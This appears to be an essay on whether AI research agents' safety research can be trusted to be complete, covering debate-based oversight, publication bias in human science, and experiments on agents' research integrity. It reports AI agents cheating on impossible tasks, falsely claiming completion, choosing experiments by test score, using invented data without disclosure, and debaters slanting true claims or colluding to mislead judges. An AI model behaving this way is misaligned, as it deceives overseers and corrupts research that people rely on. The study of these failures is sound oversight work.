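Judging breadth is one of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture, even though few could define exactly what makes the picture show one. Research directions are harder to judge because experts can all be wrong about them in the same way.

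Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 might well have judged that research on light covered a broad enough range of ideas, although almost none of it questioned the aether.

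Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI safety research can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They are particularly worried about the overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the available research, of how likely the next system is to be scheming.

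The research can mislead even if the agents doing it aren't scheming. If none of the people who graded an agent's work in training would have thought of a particular method, none of them will have penalised the agent for missing it.

Some errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. To recognise a search that was too narrow, they would likewise need to know the possible directions.

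A sceptical company could give less weight to research by AI agents. The company would then be less overconfident, but it would also get less use out of good research, and it still wouldn't know which direction was missing.

A narrow body of research can also mislead even when every study in it is correct. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a model is scheming and find none, and each had a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent and the company initially thought scheming was 50% likely, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how a scheming model behaves, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the studies would find nothing whether or not the model was scheming. The probability then falls only to about 17%.

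An eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would barely change this figure. But if a study of the same strength didn't rely on it and also found nothing, the figure would fall to about 9%. So an unexplored direction can matter a great deal even if it isn't especially promising on its own.

Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key studies, which would leave fewer connections for the company to work out. But the company would have to trust the agent to judge which studies were important. They also propose having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what a larger body of research found. A second agent would test these by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. The new studies would make the research easier to read, but they couldn't reveal a direction that the original research had missed.

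### Debate as a test of completeness

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, explains that debate relies on false claims being easier to refute than to make. The claim "nothing important was left out" seems well suited to debate, because the agent has to defend its whole search, while a rival can refute the claim by naming one important method the agent left out.

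Debate seems to help when one side conceals evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments comparing debate with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and when the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. A rival could have pointed to that evidence. But there is no evidence about the thirteenth method until somebody tests it, so a rival has to think of the method and then persuade the judge that it is worth testing.

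Debate doesn't always make judges more accurate. In one setup in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best of the four at the same gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

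A rival rewarded for every omission it finds has an incentive to name as many as possible. If it names 20 methods and only one is any good, a judge who can't tell which one is good learns little. The company can solve this problem by testing the suggestions, as long as each test takes few resources. It may therefore get more from debate by using the rival as a source of ideas than by asking a judge to decide whether the search was complete.

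A company can get a correct verdict without hearing everything it needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) notes that a debater can often choose among many true claims that would all win. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slant its claims slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and the slant can convey more information about a separate question with every round. An agent might therefore win an argument about the twelve methods while steering the company's attention away from any others. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small discrepancies that persist across rounds, which limits this strategy but requires more work from the judge.

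#### Rivals with the same blind spots

Competing agents may miss the same options. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, because the agents share weights, training data and training processes.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of thinking of the missing method. The chance that at least one of five independent rivals thinks of it is then 67%. But five copies of one model, which either all think of it or all miss it, have the same 20% chance as a single copy. If the company initially sees a 50% chance that something important is missing, silence from five independent rivals lowers this to 25%, while silence from the five copies lowers it only to 44%.

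The company can make rivals less alike by using models from different developers, giving them different literature to read, or including human experts. It can also withhold the agent's report from them so that it doesn't influence their suggestions. These steps should help, but models from different developers probably learned from much of the same published research, and human experts can share assumptions too, as the physicists did.

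Rewarding a rival for finding omissions may help even if the rival is a copy of the agent. If the agent ignored unusual methods because training taught it to produce tidy reports, a copy with this different incentive might well propose them. If the model doesn't know enough to think of such methods, the reward won't help much. If the model is scheming, the copy may try to conceal the same thing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that simple debate assumes the two sides will really oppose each other, whereas advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

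#### Combining the results of debates

Bowkis and colleagues also object that debate isn't designed to combine correlated evidence. Debate breaks a claim into logically connected steps, and a judge can check a disputed step. A safety assessment depends on many uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason, so checking each one separately doesn't show how confident the company should be in the overall assessment. Some of the smaller judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is, may also remain difficult for experts.

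One reply is that this matters less for completeness than for other claims. If a rival names a missing method and a test shows that it works, the company knows the search was incomplete without having to combine any evidence. The objection applies mainly when the rivals find nothing. The company then has to decide how strongly this suggests that the search was complete, and it will be overconfident if it counts the five copies as five separate searches. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but whether this holds for AI safety research is an open question.

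### When the company can check the result

Some of this may seem unnecessary when the company can check a result directly. If the agent reports a deception rate of 12%, the company can rerun the experiment. Carlsmith is most confident about evaluating work that aims to improve a single number, such as the score that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers try to raise. He is least confident about evaluating conceptual work such as philosophy and forecasting, where people can do little more than think and argue.

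*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that AI safety research may lack tasks whose outcomes give reasonably safe feedback. An AI company can measure how often its model deceives people in test conversations, but it can't safely give the model the power to do serious harm to see what happens. It has to rely on indirect tests, and somebody has to judge whether those tests left out anything important.

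Even when checking is safe, its value depends on what the company asked for. If the company wanted a theorem proved and got a proof that a program could verify, it wouldn't lose much if the agent had overlooked another proof. It also wouldn't lose much if it only needed a deception rate below 15%. But it asked which method reduces deception most. Rerunning the experiment can confirm the 12% rate, but it can't show whether the thirteenth method could have reached 3%.

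A verified result does limit how much the company can have missed when the measure has a known best value. No method can lower the deception rate below zero, so a verified 12% leaves at most 12 percentage points to gain. This limit applies only to what the company measured. A method could reach 1% by making the model refuse to answer most questions, and another that reached 2% with few refusals might be much more useful.

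## Studies of human research that recovered missing results and neglected questions

Readers of human research also usually lack a reference set, because papers and journals don't list the experiments that researchers ran and dropped or the questions that nobody asked. But a few fields have fairly complete lists that were made for other purposes. Drug regulators keep files on trials, a funder keeps a record of the experiments it paid for, and biologists have a catalogue of human genes. Researchers who compared these lists with the published literature found large gaps.

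### Drug trials in a regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will analyse each trial and later submit the results, including the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants as a reference set, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

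The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. They never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result. The remaining three appeared as failures. A doctor who read every article would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

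In all 11 recast trials, the drug had not significantly outperformed a placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which adds 31 newer trials to the original 74, notes that nobody could have recognised the switched results as failures without the FDA's files. It also reports that five articles disclosed a failed trial in the text but concluded in the abstract that the drug worked.

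Combining the trials gave an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for only the published trials, the average was 0.37. Most of the inflation therefore came from missing trials. The rest came from journal articles that overstated the effects found in published trials, so a reader who found all the missing trials would still have overestimated the drugs.

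Each drug beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the failed trials don't show that the drugs were useless. A trial with 150 patients, half of them on placebo, has a standard error of about 0.16, so the measured effect must be about 0.32 to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.31, roughly half of such trials will fail by chance, which is about the proportion the FDA saw.

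Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors and sponsors had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles. Because the FDA's files list only trials that companies ran, they omit any comparison that no company wanted to make.

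The gap has since narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, added 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By their count, the share of non-positive trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones, and the inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results had come in by then, although the newer trials were also about three times as large. But journals published both positive trials of vilazodone and none of its five negative ones.

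### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) is a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, so even unpublished experiments have passed a design review. For *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits started from the programme's archive of 249 experiments conducted between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and, when they found no trace of an experiment, emailed the researchers who had run it. They were able to analyse 221 of the experiments.

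| | Null results (48 experiments) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up, not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

"Null" here means that the tests failed to support most or all of the researchers' hypotheses. Most experiments with null results never reached a journal, so journal rejections don't explain most of the missing results. Among the experiments that researchers wrote up, 59% of those with null results were published, compared with 64% of those with strong results. The difference isn't statistically significant, but only 17 write-ups had null results, so this is weak evidence that editors were impartial.

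Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found null results and not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought such results had no chance of being published, even when they found them interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. Two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. The researchers were mostly anticipating what reviewers would reward, and an AI agent trained on human approval might do the same.

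Franco and colleagues relied on researchers' accounts of whether their results were significant. Their comparison couldn't show what the published papers left out, because the proposals were not public and it was often hard to tell which analyses the researchers had intended. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* partly addresses this by examining published experiments from a grant programme that makes questionnaires and data public. About 40% of the studies didn't fully report their experimental conditions, and about 70% didn't report all the outcomes on the questionnaire. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones.

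### Outcomes that changed between plan and paper

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, its methods and the outcomes it will measure before anyone knows the results. Clinical trial registries publish these records with dates. A registry entry lets readers check whether the authors reported what they had planned to measure, and it makes a missing result more suspicious.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, from the registry. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes, the measures chosen in advance as the main test of a treatment, and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 outcomes that the authors had added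 without saying so, about five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared any change to it, including dropping it, whatever the reason. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. Even so, they published only 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received.

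*COMPare* showed that papers differed from plans, but Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the reasons for changing an outcome were good or whether the changes could harm patients. They cite an earlier review in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check. The work was also slow, taking one to seven hours per trial even though the plans used for comparison had already been written.

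Trial registries often have gaps. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that 25% of published randomised trials were registered in 2005 and 52% in 2015. Registered trials don't always have posted results either. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened a results database in 2007, and *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of trials with posted results rose to 36% that year, from between 9% and 25% in earlier years. A log that automatically records an agent's experiments could avoid some of these gaps, because it wouldn't depend on researchers remembering to register.

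### Does committing in advance change the results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

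Missing trials are an unlikely explanation, because about 97% of NHLBI trials of this size are published. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

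But trials weren't randomly assigned to register or not, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow any conclusion about causes. Registration coincided exactly with the divide at 2000, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible for the fall. Ordinary heart care improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and the NHLBI became more closely involved in running trials. Later trials were also more likely to measure deaths, heart attacks and strokes, while many earlier ones had measured blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. A rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list suggests that this change in outcomes doesn't explain the fall. Seven of the 13 earlier trials that measured deaths or similar events found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

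For a registered report, the journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

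Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, so this comparison isn't randomised either. They may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, and many registered reports repeat studies with disputed findings. These choices probably explain some of the difference. But 96% is still too high to be credible. Even if 90% of the hypotheses were true, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, only about 73% of the results would be positive.

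### Inferring missing studies without a list

Readers without a registry can look for signs of missing studies in the published ones, usually with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's estimated effect against its precision. Precise studies, which are usually large, should cluster around the true effect, and small studies should scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one corner of the funnel will be empty. Statistical tests of asymmetry check whether small studies report systematically larger effects than large ones.

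Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only significant positive results. A small study with a standard error of 0.25 appears only if its estimate is at least 0.49, so the published small studies report an average effect of about 0.61. Nearly all large studies with a standard error of 0.05 appear, and their average is about 0.20. A reader who sees the effect shrink from 0.61 to 0.20 as studies get larger has good reason to suspect that some small studies are missing.

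A funnel plot can fail to reveal missing studies if the studies are all of similar size, because selection then raises their results by similar amounts, or if there are too few studies to show a pattern. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots of the published trials that Turner and colleagues had studied, and the plots show no visible asymmetry. Yet the FDA's files show that almost a third of the trials were missing. The 51 published trials covered 12 drugs, so each drug had only about four on average.

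Funnel plots can also suggest that results are missing when none are. Small trials might report larger effects because they enrol sicker patients who benefit more from treatment, even if every trial was published. Franco and colleagues add that the plot can look different depending on the measure of precision, and that the method assumes the studies measured comparable outcomes.

A reader can instead ask whether there are too many positive results. The median published antidepressant trial had 153 patients. If the drugs' true effect had been 0.41, as the published results suggested, a trial of that size would have had about a 72% chance of reaching significance. About 37 of the 51 published trials should therefore have been positive, but the journals presented 48 that way. If every trial had been that size, the chance of at least 48 positive results would have been below one in a thousand.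 A reader could have suspected selective reporting without the FDA's files, but couldn't have known whether the authors had hidden failed trials or recast them as positive. Turner and colleagues concluded that no available test was known to reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

All of these methods need several published studies of one question. They can't reveal a question that nobody has studied.

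### Genes that researchers ignore

Human genetics is unusual because researchers already have a list of genes they could study, including roughly 20,000 that carry instructions for making proteins. They can count how many papers mention each one. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) calls the neglected part of the genome the "ignorome" and reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes have almost no literature.

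In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the number of papers about each gene from 430 of its chemical, physical and biological features, such as its length and how active it is in different tissues. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen features did almost as well as all 430, and scientists had already suspected that each of the 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods. The correlation rose to 0.87 when Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers about the related genes in other species.

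Genes that were studied early also continue to receive disproportionate attention. The 16% of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 still accounted for 49% of it in 2015. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that, if these trends continue, researchers will need at least another five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

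Older methods could explain why researchers ignored some genes in the past, but modern experiments can test thousands of genes at once. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) compared the genes that had statistically significant results in such experiments ("hits") with the genes that the researchers named in their titles and abstracts. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. In 15 studies that switched genes off using the editing tool CRISPR, 9,268 genes were hits and the titles and abstracts named 18.

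The 148 abstracts had room for only a small fraction of the 18,295 genes, but the choice of which to name was biased toward well-studied ones. As a group, the hits were about as well studied as human genes in general, while the named genes were much better studied. The pattern held when Richardson and colleagues picked one gene at random from each title and abstract. Later papers that cited the experiments also mostly kept to well-studied genes.

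A neglected gene may therefore be closer to an unreported finding than to an untried direction. The researchers had already tested it, obtained a significant result and put the data in a public repository, but they didn't draw attention to it. Anyone can find the gene by comparing the repository with the abstracts, much as the company can compare its agent's run log with the report.

Researchers may avoid naming obscure genes because they expect papers about them to attract fewer citations. Richardson and colleagues found that, across biomedical research, papers on less studied genes have typically received more citations since 2001. For the large-scale experiments, how well studied a gene was made no significant difference to citations, so researchers had little citation incentive either to name an obscure gene or to leave it out.

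Researchers may also have good reasons to neglect some genes. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) finds that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. They also show weaker evolutionary constraint, so some of them may matter less. A catalogue of neglected genes doesn't show what researchers would have gained by studying them. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* identifies ignored genes linked to the disease but acknowledges that it can't yet assess how important each one is.

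The company has no complete list of methods for reducing deception comparable to geneticists' list of genes. Even geneticists have no complete list of the questions they could ask about those genes. If they wanted to study how genes work in pairs, 20,000 genes would give them about 200 million pairs to choose from.

### Undone science and the choice of questions

When no one has catalogued the neglected questions in a field, people outside research sometimes reveal some of them by asking for answers they can't find. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title as a term for research that is left unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or civil society groups often consider worth doing. For example, people living near a chemical plant may want to know about brief peaks in air pollution when the available studies report only yearly averages.

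The main advantage of this kind of reference set is that it is independent of the researchers. But it contains only questions that outsiders have already asked, and organised groups are better placed to get their questions included. A campaign for a study also doesn't show that the study would find anything. Frickel and colleagues treat the choice of research agenda as a contest between groups with different interests, so they don't offer a neutral list for measuring the gap.

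Researchers have also compared what different sponsors fund. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of corporate funding. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities it can sell. Seven examined companies' internal documents and found strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that would support the companies' legal and policy positions.

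A sponsor can steer research away from a question without hiding or distorting any results. If a food company pays only for studies of exercise, each study may be accurate and complete, yet readers will learn little about diet. Preregistration doesn't help, because the researchers report everything they planned to do. Comparing sponsors can expose the pattern, but only if a sponsor with different interests funds research on the same subject. Even then, the comparison shows only that the agendas differ. A public funder may also neglect some questions, and the comparison can't detect a question that every sponsor ignores.

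### What AI agents may inherit

AI research agents learn from this literature and search it for evidence. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that they will therefore inherit its gaps and may widen them.

Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for later tasks. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large replication published in 2016 by several laboratories found little support for it. An agent asked for ways to improve self-control might find the early studies but miss the replication. It could then propose a new treatment based on ego depletion without inventing anything or hiding anything it knew, and an automated reviewer might approve the proposal because it cites so many papers.

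To measure the distortion, Chauhan defines the null result gap as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% for the first share and 36% for the second, which comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 psychology studies. This gives a gap of 0.56.

The other two estimates are about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. The drug discovery estimate draws partly on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, which succeeded for only 11. The cancer biology estimate draws on a separate replication project. Chauhan doesn't show the subtraction for either field and describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The drug discovery and cancer biology estimates both rely on preclinical cancer research but differ by 0.25,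 which gives some idea of how rough they are.

Chauhan then estimates how much an agent could amplify the gap when it searches for papers, writes a summary and passes the work to an automated reviewer. The multipliers for these steps are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and their product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose them with related findings in mind, including the 40-point difference in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found, but nobody measured them in a working agent. Chauhan treats the product as an index, not a probability. If every multiplier were 1.1, the product would be 1.33. The definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't show an agent correcting the gap, even if the agent searches carefully for failed replications.

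The null result gap counts only published hypotheses, so it doesn't measure missing null results directly. A false positive widens it even if no study is missing. If every drug in the antidepressant trials works better than placebo, as the combined trials suggest, then the hypothesis that the drug works was true every time, but the journals presented only 94% of the published trials as successful. The null result gap is then slightly negative, even though 23 of the 74 trials were missing.

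These problems affect the measure but don't refute the argument behind it. An agent can't find a null result that nobody wrote up, and Franco and colleagues found that most null results in their sample were never written up. Even when the evidence exists, AI systems may fail to use it. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or problems.

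Chauhan concentrates on null results, but the same reasoning probably applies to neglected questions. An agent that learned about gene activity mainly from titles and abstracts would repeatedly see the 161 genes that authors had mentioned, and might rarely see the other 18,134. If it then proposed genes to study, it could repeat the researchers' preferences without being told to.

Chauhan's first proposal is to build databases of null results that agents can search, listing each study's hypothesis, method, outcome and effect size. If such a database covered methods for reducing deception, the company could see which of its twelve methods other laboratories had tried without success, and check whether its agent had mentioned those failures.

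## Experiments on whether AI agents hide results and admit it when asked

An AI agent might leave out failed studies without any motive, because of how its developers built or trained it, whereas human researchers who do so often have one, such as selling a drug or getting published. This is easier to study in agents than in people because experimenters can give an agent the same project hundreds of times and change one detail.

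*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from a research question to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory is an assistant that people can guide at any stage, while The AI Scientist v2 works without human help. The study looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only the more flattering measure of success, and selecting experiments by their test scores.

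Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the correct answer, "accept" or "reject", depends on a hidden rule. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, they could test each fault separately.

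### Choosing among five experiments

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a method on the first part, compare versions of it on the second (validation), and use the third (test) once at the end to estimate how well the chosen version will work on new data. If they choose the version by its test score, that score will tend to be too high.

To test whether the systems used test scores to choose experiments, Luo and colleagues picked five experiments from the log of each of 20 projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They showed both versions to the component that selects which experiment to pursue or report, ten times per project.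 If the component didn't use test scores, its choices would be the same for both versions.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
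| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best test score 49% of the time, even though that experiment was the worst on the other two measures. Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time. The difference may be because Agent Laboratory gives each experiment its own score between 0 and 1, while AI Scientist v2 looks at all five together, which makes a high test score easier to notice.

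The 200 trials in each column come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate projects would be, but the change in AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much. A stronger objection is that a careful researcher would also distrust an experiment with reversed scores, because one that does very well in training and badly on the test may have memorised its training data. That researcher should still disclose in the paper that the test scores influenced the choice.

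This kind of selection doesn't necessarily distort the result much. The test set had 10,000 items, so picking the best of five equally good methods would raise the reported accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The distortion would be much larger with a small test set or hundreds of experiments. Developers could prevent it fairly easily by hiding the test scores from the component that chooses the method.

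### Omissions without a motive

In the benchmark experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

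The experiment on measures of success used two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers corrupted some of the test answers so that one version or the other would be lower. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. When they listed the colour version first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting, and used other measures instead.

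Agent Laboratory left out the same measure whether it was the more or the less flattering one. Someone who read only a paper where it was the less flattering one might reasonably, but mistakenly, suspect cherry-picking. The company could make the same mistake about its own agent. If the agent tested the first five of the twelve methods on the list, it might have chosen them only because they came first. The company could check by shuffling the list and running the agent again.

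To test whether AI systems train on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 projects and 97% in a fourth, but it hadn't used the test answers. In five projects it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

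Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 projects and did not disclose it in either paper. One project reported 71%, above the ceiling of 70%. The other used invented data but reported 66%, so checking results against the ceiling would not have caught it.

### What a reader can detect

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four faults. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They inserted faults by hand where too few occurred naturally.

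| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Using only the paper, the auditor caught 32% of the projects that had selected experiments by test score and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

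With these percentages, if the fault is rare, most of the projects the auditor flags won't have it. If one project in ten has the fault, about 12% of those flagged from the paper alone will have it, which is barely better than picking projects at random. With the logs and code, the figure rises to about 22%, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely at the work but not to reject it. A newer model might do better, but no model that sees only the paper can find an experiment the paper doesn't mention.

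Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* relays the developers' replies from the journal *Science*. The replies don't dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on AI Scientist, said its developers don't advocate publishing the outputs as they are.

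Both replies make the user responsible for finding the faults. That is reasonable only if users read the logs, because the auditor could find almost nothing in the papers. NDTV also reports that Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper describes the invented data more cautiously. According to Agent Laboratory's log, the data was meant for faster training or prototyping.

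Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both on machine learning, and the underlying models are now old. AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic had marked its usual model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for retirement in August 2025. Newer models probably follow instructions about datasets and measures more reliably, but a system built on them might still select by test score if its design lets it see those scores.

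SciIntegrity-Bench, another test of research agents, suggests that the problem isn't limited to these two systems. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals AI scientist systems lack academic integrity*, the benchmark puts models in 33 situations where they can finish the task only through misconduct and should instead admit that they can't finish it honestly. The seven models tested failed in 34% of 231 runs. When the necessary data was missing, all seven generated synthetic data. The benchmark uses only situations that tempt a model to cheat, so the 34% failure rate is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary research.

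### When the agent knows which answer the user wants

Luo and colleagues' experiments gave neither system any indication of what result the user hoped for, but an employee at a company might reveal a preference by mentioning a favourite method in the instructions.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such hints on two much newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. The agents had to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Each agent did the whole analysis and wrote a conclusion 20 times under each of three prompts. Alizadeh and colleagues then classified the conclusions by hand.

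The first prompt was neutral. The second began by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
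| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

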